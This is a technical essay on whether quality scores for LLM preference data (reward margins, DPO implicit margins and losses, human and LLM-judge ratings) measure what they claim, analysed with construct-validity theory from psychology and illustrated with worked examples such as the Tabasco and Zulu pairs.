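# Construct Validity of Preference Data Quality Metrics

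## Preference data, quality scores and what construct validity means

Preference data record which of two answers to the same request a person or a program judged to be better. Developers use them late in a language model's training to make its answers more helpful, honest and safe. Each preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Large collections contain mislabelled pairs, near-ties and pairs from which the model can learn nothing more, so researchers have devised metrics that score the quality of every pair, and developers can then train on the highest-scoring ones. Some metrics use the scores of a separate model, some use the training loss, and some rely on human judges. They all raise the question that psychologists call construct validity, which is whether a score measures the property its users take it to measure.

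Two common metrics can rank the same pair in opposite ways. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* The prompt gives a short passage about Tabasco, a brand of hot sauce, and asks whether Tabasco sauce and hot sauce are the same, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The chosen response is 0, with a remark that not all hot sauce is Tabasco. The rejected response is just 1. A reward model, which is trained on preference pairs to give responses numerical scores, gave the chosen response 10.3 and the rejected one 3.4 after rescaling. The difference of 6.9 is the explicit reward margin. The language model to be trained already assigned the chosen response a much higher probability, and the same subtraction on its own probabilities gives an implicit reward margin of 6.3.

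Developers who select data by explicit margin keep pairs with a large margin, because they want a clear difference between the responses. Those who select by implicit margin keep pairs with a small one, because they want differences that the model has yet to learn. The Tabasco pair has large and nearly equal margins on both measures, so it is high quality by the explicit margin and low quality by the implicit one.

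It is hard to find evidence that would decide between them. Asking people would show whether 0 is the right answer, though even that depends on how one reads "the same", since Tabasco is a hot sauce. It would not show whether the model gains anything from the pair. Training once with the pair and once without it would test that more directly, but one pair among tens of thousands hardly changes a test result, and the answer would hold for only one model. The label doesn't help either, because a public reward model called ArmoRM assigned the labels in this dataset and also supplied the explicit scores, so the two agree by construction.

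### From pairs to rewards

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way of collecting preference pairs. A model already trained on example answers writes two responses to each prompt, and a human labeller picks one. In many newer datasets, a reward model or a strong language model picks instead.

To get from picks to numbers, developers assume that every response has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of someone picking one response over another depends on the gap between their rewards. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, gives the exact form:

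p = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have rewards of 2.0 and 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so roughly 82 labellers in 100 should pick the first response. A gap of zero gives 50 in 100, and a gap of 3 gives 95. Rewards of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give 82, because only the gap matters. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to every reward for a given prompt doesn't change any predicted preference. A single reward therefore has no fixed zero, which is one reason quality metrics use margins between rewards.

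The formula also assumes that a large preference and a consistent preference are the same thing. If every labeller slightly prefers the response with the tidier last sentence, p is close to 1 and the reward gap must be wide, even though the improvement is trivial. Anyone who uses a reward margin to measure how much better one response is than another relies on this assumption.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the differences between its scores fit the labels. The loss on one pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is about 0.20 for the illustrative rewards above. If the labeller had picked the other response, the loss would be 1.70, and training would push the two scores together and then reverse their order. Each label records only which response the labeller preferred, so the reward model must infer the size of any margin from patterns across many pairs. In the classical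 method, reinforcement learning then trains the language model to earn high rewards. A penalty, weighted by β, discourages it from moving far from a reference model, normally a copy of the starting model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward r, the language model π that best balances reward against the penalty gives each response y to a prompt x the probability

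π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model, and Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the equation for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Z(x) takes a lot of computation to estimate, but β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the reward of one response from that of another response to the same prompt. The other term, β log(π/π_ref), is the implicit reward. It is high for responses that the model is more likely to give than the reference model is. DPO puts implicit rewards into the same Bradley-Terry loss and trains the language model on it directly.

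Suppose β is 0.1 and the model assigns the chosen response 20 times the probability that the reference model does, and the rejected response half the probability. The implicit rewards are 0.30 and −0.07, the implicit margin is 0.37, and the implied chance of a correct pick is 59%. During training, DPO weights each pair by how wrongly the model orders it, so a pair with a large margin in the right direction barely changes the model. That gives developers a reason to look for pairs with small implicit margins.

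Before training starts, the model and its reference are identical, so every implicit reward is zero. Huang and colleagues therefore borrowed a variant of the reward from SimPO, a related training method. This variant drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability of the words in the response. The implicit margin of the Tabasco pair was calculated this way.

### The datasets that recur

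Most experiments on pair quality use one or more of three collections. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) contains 63,967 instructions, each with four responses drawn from a pool of 17 models. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Later researchers often keep only the prompts, sample new responses from the model they mean to train, and use a reward model to choose the best and the worst. "UltraFeedback" in a paper's title or tables can therefore refer to labels that didn't come from GPT-4. The Tabasco pair comes from one of these variants.

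Anthropic's HH-RLHF consists of dialogues in which people picked the more helpful or the more harmless of two replies. Cui and colleagues count 118,263 pairs in its helpfulness part alone. TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts, with human judgments of which summary is better. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses both collections as well as UltraFeedback, on which it finds only a weak correlation between explicit and implicit margins.

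### Why nobody can read quality off directly

A construct is a property, such as hunger, that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from measurements. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) points out that a clock can measure the hours since an animal last ate, but someone who means by hunger a need for food will not accept this as the definition, because it ignores how much energy the animal has spent since. The quality of a preference pair is also a construct. Researchers can judge it against several standards, but each is itself a fallible measurement.

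Human labels are the obvious candidate. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that some recorded choices are non-attitudes (answers from people who have no real opinion), some are preferences formed only when the question is asked, and some are artefacts of how it is asked. Behavioural scientists can look for such cases by repeating the question later or rewording it, but developers who train on human feedback do not routinely run these checks.

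A strong model's judgments also have problems. Huang and colleagues show a question about a film plot for which the correct response was "No answer" because the text did not contain the information. The reward model scored an invented answer 6.2 points higher. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on GPT-4's judgments alone, and it agreed with human choices on 66.7% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs and 66.8% of the summaries. They report these figures as accuracy, which treats the human choice as correct. Because both the model and the humans can be wrong, the figures measure only how often they agree and do not show which was wrong about the other third.

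Psychologists had faced this problem before. Cronbach and Meehl imagine checking a drawing test for "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient shows no rigidity on the test, but the psychiatrist rates him rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. They argue that the blotter shouldn't count for more than the drawing unless someone has already shown that the psychiatrist measures the trait well. Without that evidence, calling the rating the criterion and the drawing the test is just a habit of terminology.

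Preference data are meant to produce better models, so training results seem the strongest standard for judging a pair's quality. Those results depend on the model as well as the pair. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses influence functions, which estimate how much a single training example changes performance on held-out data, and finds that some pairs help one model and harm another. If "quality" means training value, then a pair has no single quality that holds across models.

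### Validity without a criterion

From 1950 to 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked on what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. The term construct validity came from a subcommittee, Meehl and R. C. Challman, who were studying projective techniques such as inkblot tests. Older validation methods required an accepted standard to check a test against. An employer can compare scores on a block-handling test with later output at work, and a teacher can check that a spelling test samples the words on the syllabus. Neither method works for a test of anxiety, because no single observation or list of questions defines anxiety.

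Cronbach and Meehl proposed inferring what a test measures from a pattern of results. In their hypothetical example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test could be measuring anxiety or academic ambition. Scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. They hardly correlate with vocational aims or social class, although a measure of ambition should. Together, these results favor anxiety, though a later result could change that interpretation.

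Such an argument relies on stated links among constructs and between constructs and observations, which together form what they called a nomological network. Temperature has a rich network. People first trusted the mercury column because it rose when things felt hot, but it then proved more consistent than touch. Observers agreed on the reading, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same point, and gas pressure changed almost in step with the column. People now trust a thermometer over their sense of touch. A metric for preference pairs could likewise become more trusted than the human labels it was based on, but it would need to show comparable regularities.

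One link that is easy to check is whether a score separates groups already known to differ on the construct, which is called a known-groups test. When the psychologists Thurstone and Chave built a scale of attitudes toward the church, they confirmed that church members scored differently from people who did not attend. Cronbach and Meehl add that a perfect separation would be suspicious, because some churchgoers dislike the church, and a scale that failed to detect any of them would be measuring attendance.

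A score's ability to predict outcomes is also evidence of its validity. For example, learner drivers who score well on a driving test should have fewer accidents later. But the outcome has to be independent of the score. If a firm promotes staff based on an aptitude test and then cites the promotions as proof that the test works, the evidence is circular, because the score produced the outcome that was supposed to check it. This is called criterion contamination, and it also occurs when a closely related measure produced the outcome. Using the labels on the Tabasco dataset to test the explicit margin would have the same problem.

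Four years later, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that the value of agreement between two measures depends on how different the measures are. Agreement between two attempts by nearly the same method is reliability, as when a person steps on a bathroom scale twice and reads the same weight. The two readings can agree even if the scale is always three kilos off. Agreement between very different methods is convergent validity, as when a pedometer and a satellite watch give the same length for a walk. Because methods can be more or less independent, there is no sharp line between reliability and validity.

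Agreement can also be too high. A mathematics exam that ranks pupils almost exactly as a reading exam does is probably testing reading. It lacks discriminant validity, the evidence that a measure does more than track a different construct. In the data that Campbell and Fiske reviewed, the most common cause of excessive agreement was method variance, which makes scores agree because they share a way of measuring. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty, and the two sets of ratings correlated 0.74. The courtesy ratings correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings seem to have reflected something about rating, perhaps a general liking for certain classmates, far more than courtesy. Two reward models trained on the same labels might agree for a similar reason. To reveal such cases, Campbell and Fiske proposed a grid that crosses several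 traits with several methods.

The modern view is broader. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) rejects the division of validity into separate, substitutable types and treats all the evidence as bearing on what the scores mean. On this view, validity belongs to an interpretation, and the same test can support one interpretation and fail another. An explicit margin might be a fair sign of label correctness but a poor sign of training value, so any claim that it is valid has to specify the interpretation. According to Messick, an interpretation can fail because the measure is too narrow, like a driving test that never leaves quiet streets, or because it picks up something extraneous, like the reading load in the mathematics exam. Messick also counted the social consequences of using a score as part of its validity, which some measurement specialists thought made the concept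 cover too much.

Construct validity theory was developed for tests of people, but Messick's article applies the same principles to scores for groups, situations and objects, such as the quality of artistic products. By that reasoning, the theory can also be applied to scores for preference pairs.

### How often AI researchers supply the evidence

The best count concerns benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare language models. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts read 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, and the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and even a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better could count as evidence.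 About a third (35.2%) compared their results with another benchmark for a similar property, which is the minimum for convergent evidence. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

Two readers coded the same 46 papers for the review, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was moderate, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review's exact percentages are therefore less certain than its general findings.

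There is less evidence about metrics that score single training pairs. No published study appears to have put reward margins, losses and human ratings through the full set of checks. The available evidence comes from experiments that researchers ran for other purposes, often to show that a way of selecting data improves training. Huang and colleagues, for instance, trained models on the top 40% of pairs by each of several metrics and compared the results to find out which metric to use. Their experiment, like most of the evidence on the subject, has to be reinterpreted as a test of what the metrics measure.

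## How the three kinds of score are computed and where they conflict

Quality scores for preference pairs come from a reward model, a language model's own probabilities, or judges. In each case, researchers feed in a pair, apply a formula to get a number, and decide whether to keep the pairs with high or low numbers. Papers that use the same name for a score often differ on one of these steps. Some groups compute nearly the same number but make opposite choices about which pairs to keep.

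### Scores from a reward model

The explicit margin uses the score r that a reward model gives each response:

explicit margin = r(chosen) − r(rejected)

Huang and colleagues take the absolute value of this difference. This changes nothing in their data, because their labels came from the same reward model, so the chosen response always has the higher score. Deng and colleagues keep the sign, which matters when the labels came from people or another model, because a negative margin then means that the reward model scored the rejected response higher.

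Averaging several reward models reduces the effect of any one model's quirks. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes training ten reward models on the same preference data in different random orders, then taking the mean and standard deviation of the ten margins for each pair. One example pair has a mean of 9.16 and another has 0.0027, which is almost a tie. A third has a mean of −5.86 and a standard deviation of only 0.75, which is possible only if all ten models preferred the rejected response. The paper calls the mean "preference strength", which is an interpretation, since a large margin may reflect consistency instead.

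Most users of explicit margins keep the pairs with large margins, and Deng and colleagues give a mathematical argument for doing so. They assume that a label depends on the true difference in reward plus a random error. For example, an error of −1 reverses the label if the true difference is 0.5, but not if it is 3. Wrong labels are therefore more common among pairs with small margins. A model fitted to a mixture of right and wrong labels underestimates the strength of preferences, which they call parameter shrinkage. If the errors were large enough to make the labels random, the best-fitting model would predict no preference between responses.

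Keeping only pairs with large observed margins removes most reversed labels. It also favors pairs whose errors happened to inflate the margin, so the model learns preferences that are somewhat too strong. Deng and colleagues rely on this second distortion to offset the first. How well the two cancel depends on the size of the errors, which nobody observes.

### Scores from the language model's own probabilities

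Every implicit margin starts from the probabilities that a language model π assigns to the two responses. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so its log-probability is a sum over tokens. The DPO version compares each response with a reference model and multiplies by β:

implicit margin = β [log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))]

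The implicit margin measures how far training has moved the model toward the chosen response compared with the rejected one. It is zero before training. Researchers work around this in several ways, and the resulting "implicit margins" are different quantities.

Deng and colleagues first train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using DPO on 2,000 randomly chosen pairs, and compare it with the same model before training. They leave β out of the score, which changes the units but not the ranking. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, instead compare a model that other researchers had already aligned with DPO with its checkpoint from before alignment. They then train different models, so the score measures how difficult a pair is for the borrowed model rather than for the models being trained.

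Huang and colleagues use SimPO's average log-probability per token, computed with the model they are about to train. This average reflects how predictable the response is to the model, whether or not preference training made it so. For the Tabasco pair, the DPO formula gives exactly 0 before this training starts, and the SimPO formula gives 6.3.

Averaging over tokens may put very short responses at a disadvantage. Suppose, for illustration, that the first token of any response is hard to predict, with a log-probability of −8, and that each later token is easy, at −0.5. A one-token response scores −8, while a 15-token response scores −1 because fourteen easy tokens dilute the hard one. This gap of 7 doesn't depend on which response is right. In the Tabasco pair, the low-scoring response was a bare "1" and the other included an explanation, so the implicit margin of 6.3 could reflect the form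 of the responses as well as the model's ability to answer the question.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, use another version of the margin that keeps the reference model and also divides by length. They train five models, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and score every pair with the model that did not train on its prompt. They use the margins to adjust a training loss, not to select data.

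Dividing by length can reverse the sign of the implicit margin. If training raised the log-probability of a 100-token chosen response by 10 and that of a 10-token rejected response by 5, the summed margin is 5 in favor of the chosen response. Per token, the gains are 0.1 and 0.5, so the margin is −0.4. Readers therefore can't reproduce a selection described only as "small implicit margins". They also need to know which model supplied the probabilities, which reference model it was compared with, whether the margin was divided by length, and whether the selection used the margin's sign or only its size.

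The usual argument for favoring pairs with small implicit margins is that DPO gives them more weight in training. Qi and colleagues give the weight as σ(−m), where m is the implicit margin with β included, so the weight is 0.50 at a margin of 0 and 0.12 at a margin of 2. They add that the model is least certain which response is better when the margin is near zero, so the label should be most informative there.

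The weight keeps rising as the margin falls below zero, however, and reaches 0.88 at a margin of −2. Qi and colleagues set this region aside in their derivation, arguing that negative margins are undesirable and that well-aligned data should not contain them. But a footnote explains that they rank pairs by the numerical value of the margin, not its absolute value, so their selection rule takes the most negative pairs first. The argument from uncertainty supports keeping pairs near zero, while the rule starts with pairs on which the model confidently disagrees with the label. The ranking also ignores how sensitive the margin is to the model's parameters, which varies between pairs and affects the size of the update.

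### Subtracting one margin from the other

Huang and colleagues propose a score that combines both margins, and they derive it from the DPO equation for the optimal model. At that optimum, the implicit margin of every pair equals its explicit margin. The distance between the two margins should then show how far the current model still has to go:

M₁ = |explicit margin − implicit margin|

Both margins are signed in this formula. DPO only pushes the implicit margin up, so a pair whose implicit margin is already too large is not useful for training. Huang and colleagues therefore drop the outer absolute value and call the result M₊. They then find a problem with M₊, which they illustrate with the film-plot question from the previous section.

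The question is what Zulu soldiers are called, and the rejected response, "No answer", is the correct one. The chosen response is "Impis", a word for Zulu war bands that appears nowhere in the plot summary. The reward model gave the two responses 11.2 and 5.0, so the explicit margin is 6.2. The language model's own scores were −8.9 and −3.4, so the implicit margin is −5.5. Then

M₊ = 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7

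This is nearly seven times the dataset average. A developer who selected pairs by M₊ would pick this one and train the model to give the wrong answer.

The final score, which Huang and colleagues call alignment potential, takes the absolute value of each margin before subtracting:

M_AP = |explicit margin| − |implicit margin| = 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7

The average M_AP in the dataset is about 1.3, so the Zulu pair now counts as low quality. The Tabasco pair scores 6.9 − 6.3 = 0.6 and also counts as low quality, but in its case because the model already ranks its two responses in the labelled order.

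The absolute values help with the Zulu pair because the reward model was wrong and the language model was right. If the reward model had been right and the language model wrong by the same amounts, M_AP would still be 0.7, and the developer would discard a pair that could have corrected a serious mistake. Because the formula can't distinguish these cases, using it assumes that when the two models strongly disagree, the reward model is more often wrong, or at least that such pairs are too risky to use. The language model may also have been right about the Zulu pair partly because of the length effect described above, since the response it scored low was only one word long.

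Huang and colleagues also prove a theorem about learning speed in a simplified setting with a fixed list of possible responses and known true rewards. In this setting, a procedure that always trains on the pair with the largest M₁ needs less than half as many steps as random sampling to reduce the error by the same proportion. In their simulation with ten possible responses, random sampling took about six times as many steps. The proof does not cover M_AP, which equals M₁ only when the model already orders the pair as the reward model does, with a margin no larger than the reward model's. The procedure would prioritize the Zulu pair, whose M₁ is 11.7, because it treats the target rewards as correct.

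The explicit and implicit margins must also be in the same units before they can be subtracted. In the derivation they are, because the optimal model's implicit rewards are on the same scale as the explicit ones. In practice, the explicit margin comes from an unrelated reward model and the implicit margin from SimPO's formula. Huang and colleagues therefore divide each margin by its standard deviation across the dataset and multiply the implicit margin by a weight α, which they choose from five values between 0.25 and 5.

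The choice of α can change which pairs M_AP ranks highest. In an illustrative case, pair A has an explicit margin of 3 standard deviations and an implicit margin of 2, while pair B has margins of 1.5 and 0.2. With α at 0.25, A scores higher (2.5 to 1.45), but with α at 1, B does (1.3 to 1.0). As α shrinks toward zero, the ranking approaches that of the explicit margin, and as α grows, it approaches a ranking that favors small implicit margins.

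Deng and colleagues combine the same two ingredients in the opposite way. They convert each margin to a number p between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the label is right, and combine the numbers as if they were independent pieces of evidence:

P = p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)]

If p₁ and p₂ are both 0.7, P is 0.84. If they are 0.9 and 0.2, P is 0.69. P is highest when both margins are large and positive, so pairs on which both models strongly agree with the label rank near the top. M_AP ranks these pairs low because Huang and colleagues treat the implicit margin as a measure of what the language model has already learned. Deng and colleagues use it as a second check on whether the label is correct.

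### Validation loss and learned step

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, use losses instead of margins. They split the preference data at random into two halves, train one model on each half with DPO, and have each model score the half it did not see. They repeat this with two more random splits, which gives six models in total and three losses per pair, and then average each pair's losses. They treat pairs with a high average loss as difficult and discard them. On UltraFeedback they keep the easiest half.

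Gao and colleagues use the loss as a substitute for the learned step, which takes too much computation to measure on a large dataset because every pair must be scored after every training update. The learned step is the first step after which a pair's implicit margin stays above 0.4, and a late one marks a difficult pair. They measure it only on pairs outside the training set, so that the result doesn't depend on when the model trained on the pair. They found that the loss and the learned step rank pairs in much the same way.

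The loss is also a restatement of the implicit margin. For a fixed model, reference model and β, the DPO loss on a pair with implicit margin m is

loss = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m))

The pair enters this formula only through m. As m rises, e^(−m) falls and so does the loss, without exception. The formula can also be run backwards:

m = −log(e^loss − 1)

The loss therefore determines the margin exactly, and sorting pairs by loss reverses their order by signed margin. The two scores are the same measurement on different scales. The learned step tracks this same quantity over time, since its margin threshold of 0.4 is equivalent to a loss of 0.513.

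Agreement between the two scores is therefore not evidence of convergent validity. If implicit margins and losses computed on the same pairs with the same model gave perfectly matching rankings, the match would follow from algebra, whether or not either score measures difficulty.

Averaging over models makes the equivalence between margin and loss approximate. Suppose three models give pair A implicit margins of 1, 1 and 1, and give pair B margins of 4, 4 and −3.5. Pair B has the higher average margin, 1.5 against 1, so it is easier by that measure. But its average loss is also higher, 1.19 against 0.31, because the model that gets it badly wrong adds 3.53 to the total and the other two add almost nothing. Loss is a curved function of the margin, so averaging losses penalizes disagreement between models, while averaging margins does not. The difference is negligible when the models nearly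 agree. Comparing a margin from one paper with a loss from another introduces larger differences, since the models and the training data also differ.

### What the absolute value hides

The equivalence holds only for the signed margin. The table below lists three implicit margins, each with its loss, its update weight, and the selection rule that would choose a pair with that margin first.

| Implicit margin | Absolute value | Loss | Update weight | Rule that takes it first |
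|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 | Largest margin, or lowest loss |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | Smallest absolute margin |
| −2 | 2 | 2.127 | 0.88 | Smallest signed margin, or highest loss |

The first and last pairs have the same absolute margin, but the loss on the last is almost 17 times as high. The model scores the response labeled as preferred higher than the other response in the first pair, and lower by the same amount in the last. A rule that keeps only pairs with small absolute margins rejects both. The losses differ by exactly 2 because reversing the label on any pair with margin m changes its loss by m.

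In one example from Huang and colleagues, the user proposes a game of taking turns adding sentences to a story. Both responses accept cheerfully and ask for the first sentence. The chosen response scored −3.7 and the rejected one −2.9, so the model slightly preferred the rejected response. The signed margin is −0.8, but the metric records the absolute value, 0.8. Losing the sign matters little here because the two responses are nearly identical. For the Zulu pair, however, the recorded 5.5 doesn't show that the model favored the correct answer over the one labelled as chosen.

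Once the signs are restored, the three groups that select by signed margins or losses disagree mainly about which end of the scale to keep. Qi and colleagues start with the most negative margins and keep 10% of the data. Gao and colleagues discard the pairs with the highest loss, which by the same formula have the most negative margins. Deng and colleagues also favor the positive end, keeping the pairs with the most positive margins, and they criticize the use of absolute values because it treats the two extremes alike. The groups used different models, so their lists would not be exact reversals of one another. Still, Gao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both describe pairs at the negative end as "difficult". Gao and colleagues remove these pairs as harmful, while Qi and colleagues seek them out as informative, and both groups report that their choice improved training.

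### Scores from people

Human-judged scores come in two main forms, a strength label and an agreement share. In the *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset (2024), annotators recorded how strongly they preferred one response over the other on a scale from −3 to 3, where the sign shows which response they preferred. Each pair's label is the average of its three most similar annotations, rounded to the nearest whole number.

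Suppose five annotators answer 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3. The three most similar answers are 2, 2 and 1, which average 1.67 and round to 2. The published label shows a clear preference, but only three of the five annotators (60%) agreed with it. The creators discard outlying answers to keep them from distorting the average, but this also hides real disagreement. Agreement among the raw labels was only moderate.

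Pairs that round to zero count as ties, and developers normally leave them out of training. Khorasani and colleagues report that excluding ties left 6,766 of the 8,677 training records in HelpSteer2-Preference, and 36,299 of 38,459 in its larger successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). HelpSteer2-Preference therefore lost more than a fifth of its records before anyone could apply a quality metric.

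Strength and agreement can rank the same two pairs in opposite orders. If all five annotators answer 1 for the first pair, the agreement share is 100% and the average strength is 1. If four answer 3 and one answers −1 for the second pair, the share is 80% and the average strength is 2.2. The first pair has the more reliable label, but the second probably has the larger difference in quality. Reward margins cannot capture this distinction, because the Bradley-Terry model treats consistency and strength as the same thing.

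The Bradley-Terry formula can convert agreement shares into reward margins. If a share p of annotators picks the chosen response, the margin is log(p / (1 − p)). With five annotators, a 3–2 vote gives 0.41 and a 4–1 vote gives 1.39. A unanimous vote gives infinity, so a handful of votes is little help in estimating the margin for clear-cut pairs. Most datasets have only one vote per pair, so every share is 100% and every margin is infinite.

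In training, a strength label usually serves as a target. Khorasani and colleagues subtract it, scaled by a factor τ, from the implicit margin m, so the loss on a pair with strength k is −log σ(m − τk). To reach the same loss, the model must separate the two responses more widely when people preferred one more strongly. With τ = 1 and m = 2, the loss is 0.31 for a pair with strength 1 and 1.31 for a pair with strength 3.

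This treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 2 to 3. Khorasani and colleagues found that stronger labels go with greater agreement from an annotator whose answer they had held back, but they point out that this supports only the order of the labels, not the equal spacing. A strength of 3 means "much better", and nobody has shown that it is three times a strength of 1.

Datasets with only binary choices contain no strength labels. *ResponseRank* (2025) proposes inferring strength from other data recorded about each response. The method compares these data only within groups of similar responses, such as those from a single annotator, so that differences in people's habits are not mistaken for differences in strength. It produces a ranking from weak to strong within each group, with no units.

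### Scores from a language model used as a judge

Human labels are expensive, so many developers ask a strong language model for ratings instead. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) cites an estimate of about $0.67 per human annotation and puts the cost of scoring a sample with GPT-4o's help at about half a cent. The model may grade each response separately, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback, and subtracting one grade from the other then gives a margin much like the explicit one. It may also compare the two responses directly and report how much better one is.

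Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, took the second approach. They had GPT-4 sort pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data into four categories, from "distinctly superior" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. GPT-4 used the whole range, but the margins of ordinary reward models trained on such data clustered around zero. Qin and colleagues take this as a sign that these models cannot tell good responses from bad ones. The small margins could also arise because the reward models estimated how consistently people would choose a response, while GPT-4 rated how much better it was. A reward model fitted to labels from people who often disagree should predict probabilities near 50%, and therefore small margins, even for pairs on which one response is clearly better by some other standard.

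Lee and colleagues raise a different objection, that margins don't measure how good the responses are. A pair of responses that a judge rates 9 and 8 has the same margin as a pair rated 3 and 2, but only the first pair gives the model a good response to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore compute the mean and variance of the scores for each prompt's responses. The scores can come from a language model judge, a reward model, or a measure of similarity to a reference answer written by a strong model. With two responses scored a and b, the variance is (a − b)²/4, so ranking pairs by variance is the same as ranking them by absolute margin.

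They regard low variance combined with a high average as best. Like those who favor small implicit margins, they argue that a model learns little when one response is obviously better. They first set aside the third of the data with the highest variance, then split the rest by average score. In one version they take the scores from ArmoRM, the reward model that labelled the Tabasco pair. On a dataset with two responses per prompt, the first step would remove the pairs that users of the explicit margin rank highest.

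## What "quality" could refer to, and what each meaning predicts

Lee and colleagues would discard many of the pairs that Deng and colleagues would keep. Both could be right if they want different things from a pair. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) point out in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that researchers know little about why one preference dataset is better than another, and have not settled what "better" means. The same is true of single pairs, where "quality" covers at least four properties.

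### Four properties that a score might measure

Label correctness is whether the response labelled "chosen" is better by a stated standard, such as accuracy. Preference strength is how much better one response is than the other by that standard. Neither depends on which model trains on the pair. Difficulty is how hard it is for a given model to learn the labelled ranking. Training value is how much training on the pair improves a given model on a given measure.

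An invented example shows how these meanings differ. A user asks how many days February had in 1900. The answer is 28, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. In one preference pair, the chosen response is "28" and the rejected response is "29". The label is correct, and the preference is strong when judged by accuracy. The pair will be difficult for a small model that has learned only that every fourth year is a leap year, and training on it may teach the model the exception.

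If the rejected response also gives 28 but misspells a word, the label is still correct, though the two responses are nearly tied. If the rejected response says that February is a kind of fish, the preference is strong again, but almost any model already ranks the two correctly, so training on the pair would not improve it.

Swapping the labels on the original pair, so that "29" is chosen, makes the label wrong but leaves the responses as far apart as before. The small model has a low loss on this pair because it makes the same mistake as the labeller, and training on the pair would reinforce that mistake. A larger model that has learned the rule for centuries would have a high loss. A high loss can therefore mean that the pair is hard or that its label is wrong, and a low loss can mean that the model has already learned what the pair teaches or that it shares the labeller's error.

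Training value also depends on how improvement is measured. Shen and colleagues swapped the labels on 30% of the pairs in four datasets and trained reward models on the altered datasets. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs, and the researchers call the datasets extremely robust to noise. The lower figure is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing gives 50% accuracy. For example, if the best accuracy were 70%, 79% of it would be about 55%.

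The swapped labels also pushed the models' predicted probabilities toward 50%. On UltraFeedback, this improved calibration, even though the labels were wrong and did harm by another measure. The calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

### A network of predictions

To find out which of these properties a score measures, researchers need to say how each should behave. These statements form what Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network. Some of the statements must involve observations, or no result could count against the theory. Researchers learn more about a construct by adding statements or making existing ones more precise. Physicists measure the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory in entirely different ways, but they can call both "temperature" because their theory ties both measurements to one quantity.

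Correct predictions support a measure more strongly when they are varied than when they are similar. Psychologists built one scale of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, from the answers of patients diagnosed as psychopathic. Later studies found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and students whose classmates thought them irresponsible. Cronbach and Meehl remark that clinicians familiar with the scale would readily have guessed these results, though it is hard to describe any behavior the groups share. By the same logic, a score that predicts both annotators' agreement and a small model's mistakes has better support than one that predicts results on three similar benchmarks.

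Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists use such networks to quantify validity, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

The table below gives a small network for preference pairs. Its predictions follow from the definitions of the four constructs, not from an established theory. A plus sign means that a valid score should rise, a minus sign that it should fall, a zero that it should stay the same, and ± that it should change, in either direction.

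| Construct | Change | Sign | Result that would count against the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label correctness | Developers train a different model | 0 | Pairs change places in the ranking |
| Label correctness | Someone swaps a correct label | − | The score stays the same or rises |
| Preference strength | Annotators agree more about which response is better | + | Agreement is no higher on high-scoring pairs |
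| Preference strength | Someone swaps the label | 0 | The size of the score changes |
| Difficulty | The model has more capacity, and the label is correct | − | Scores are no lower for larger models of the same family |
| Training value | The model learns the pair | − | The score stays as high as before |
| Training value | A model with different knowledge trains on the pair | ± | The ranking is identical for both models |

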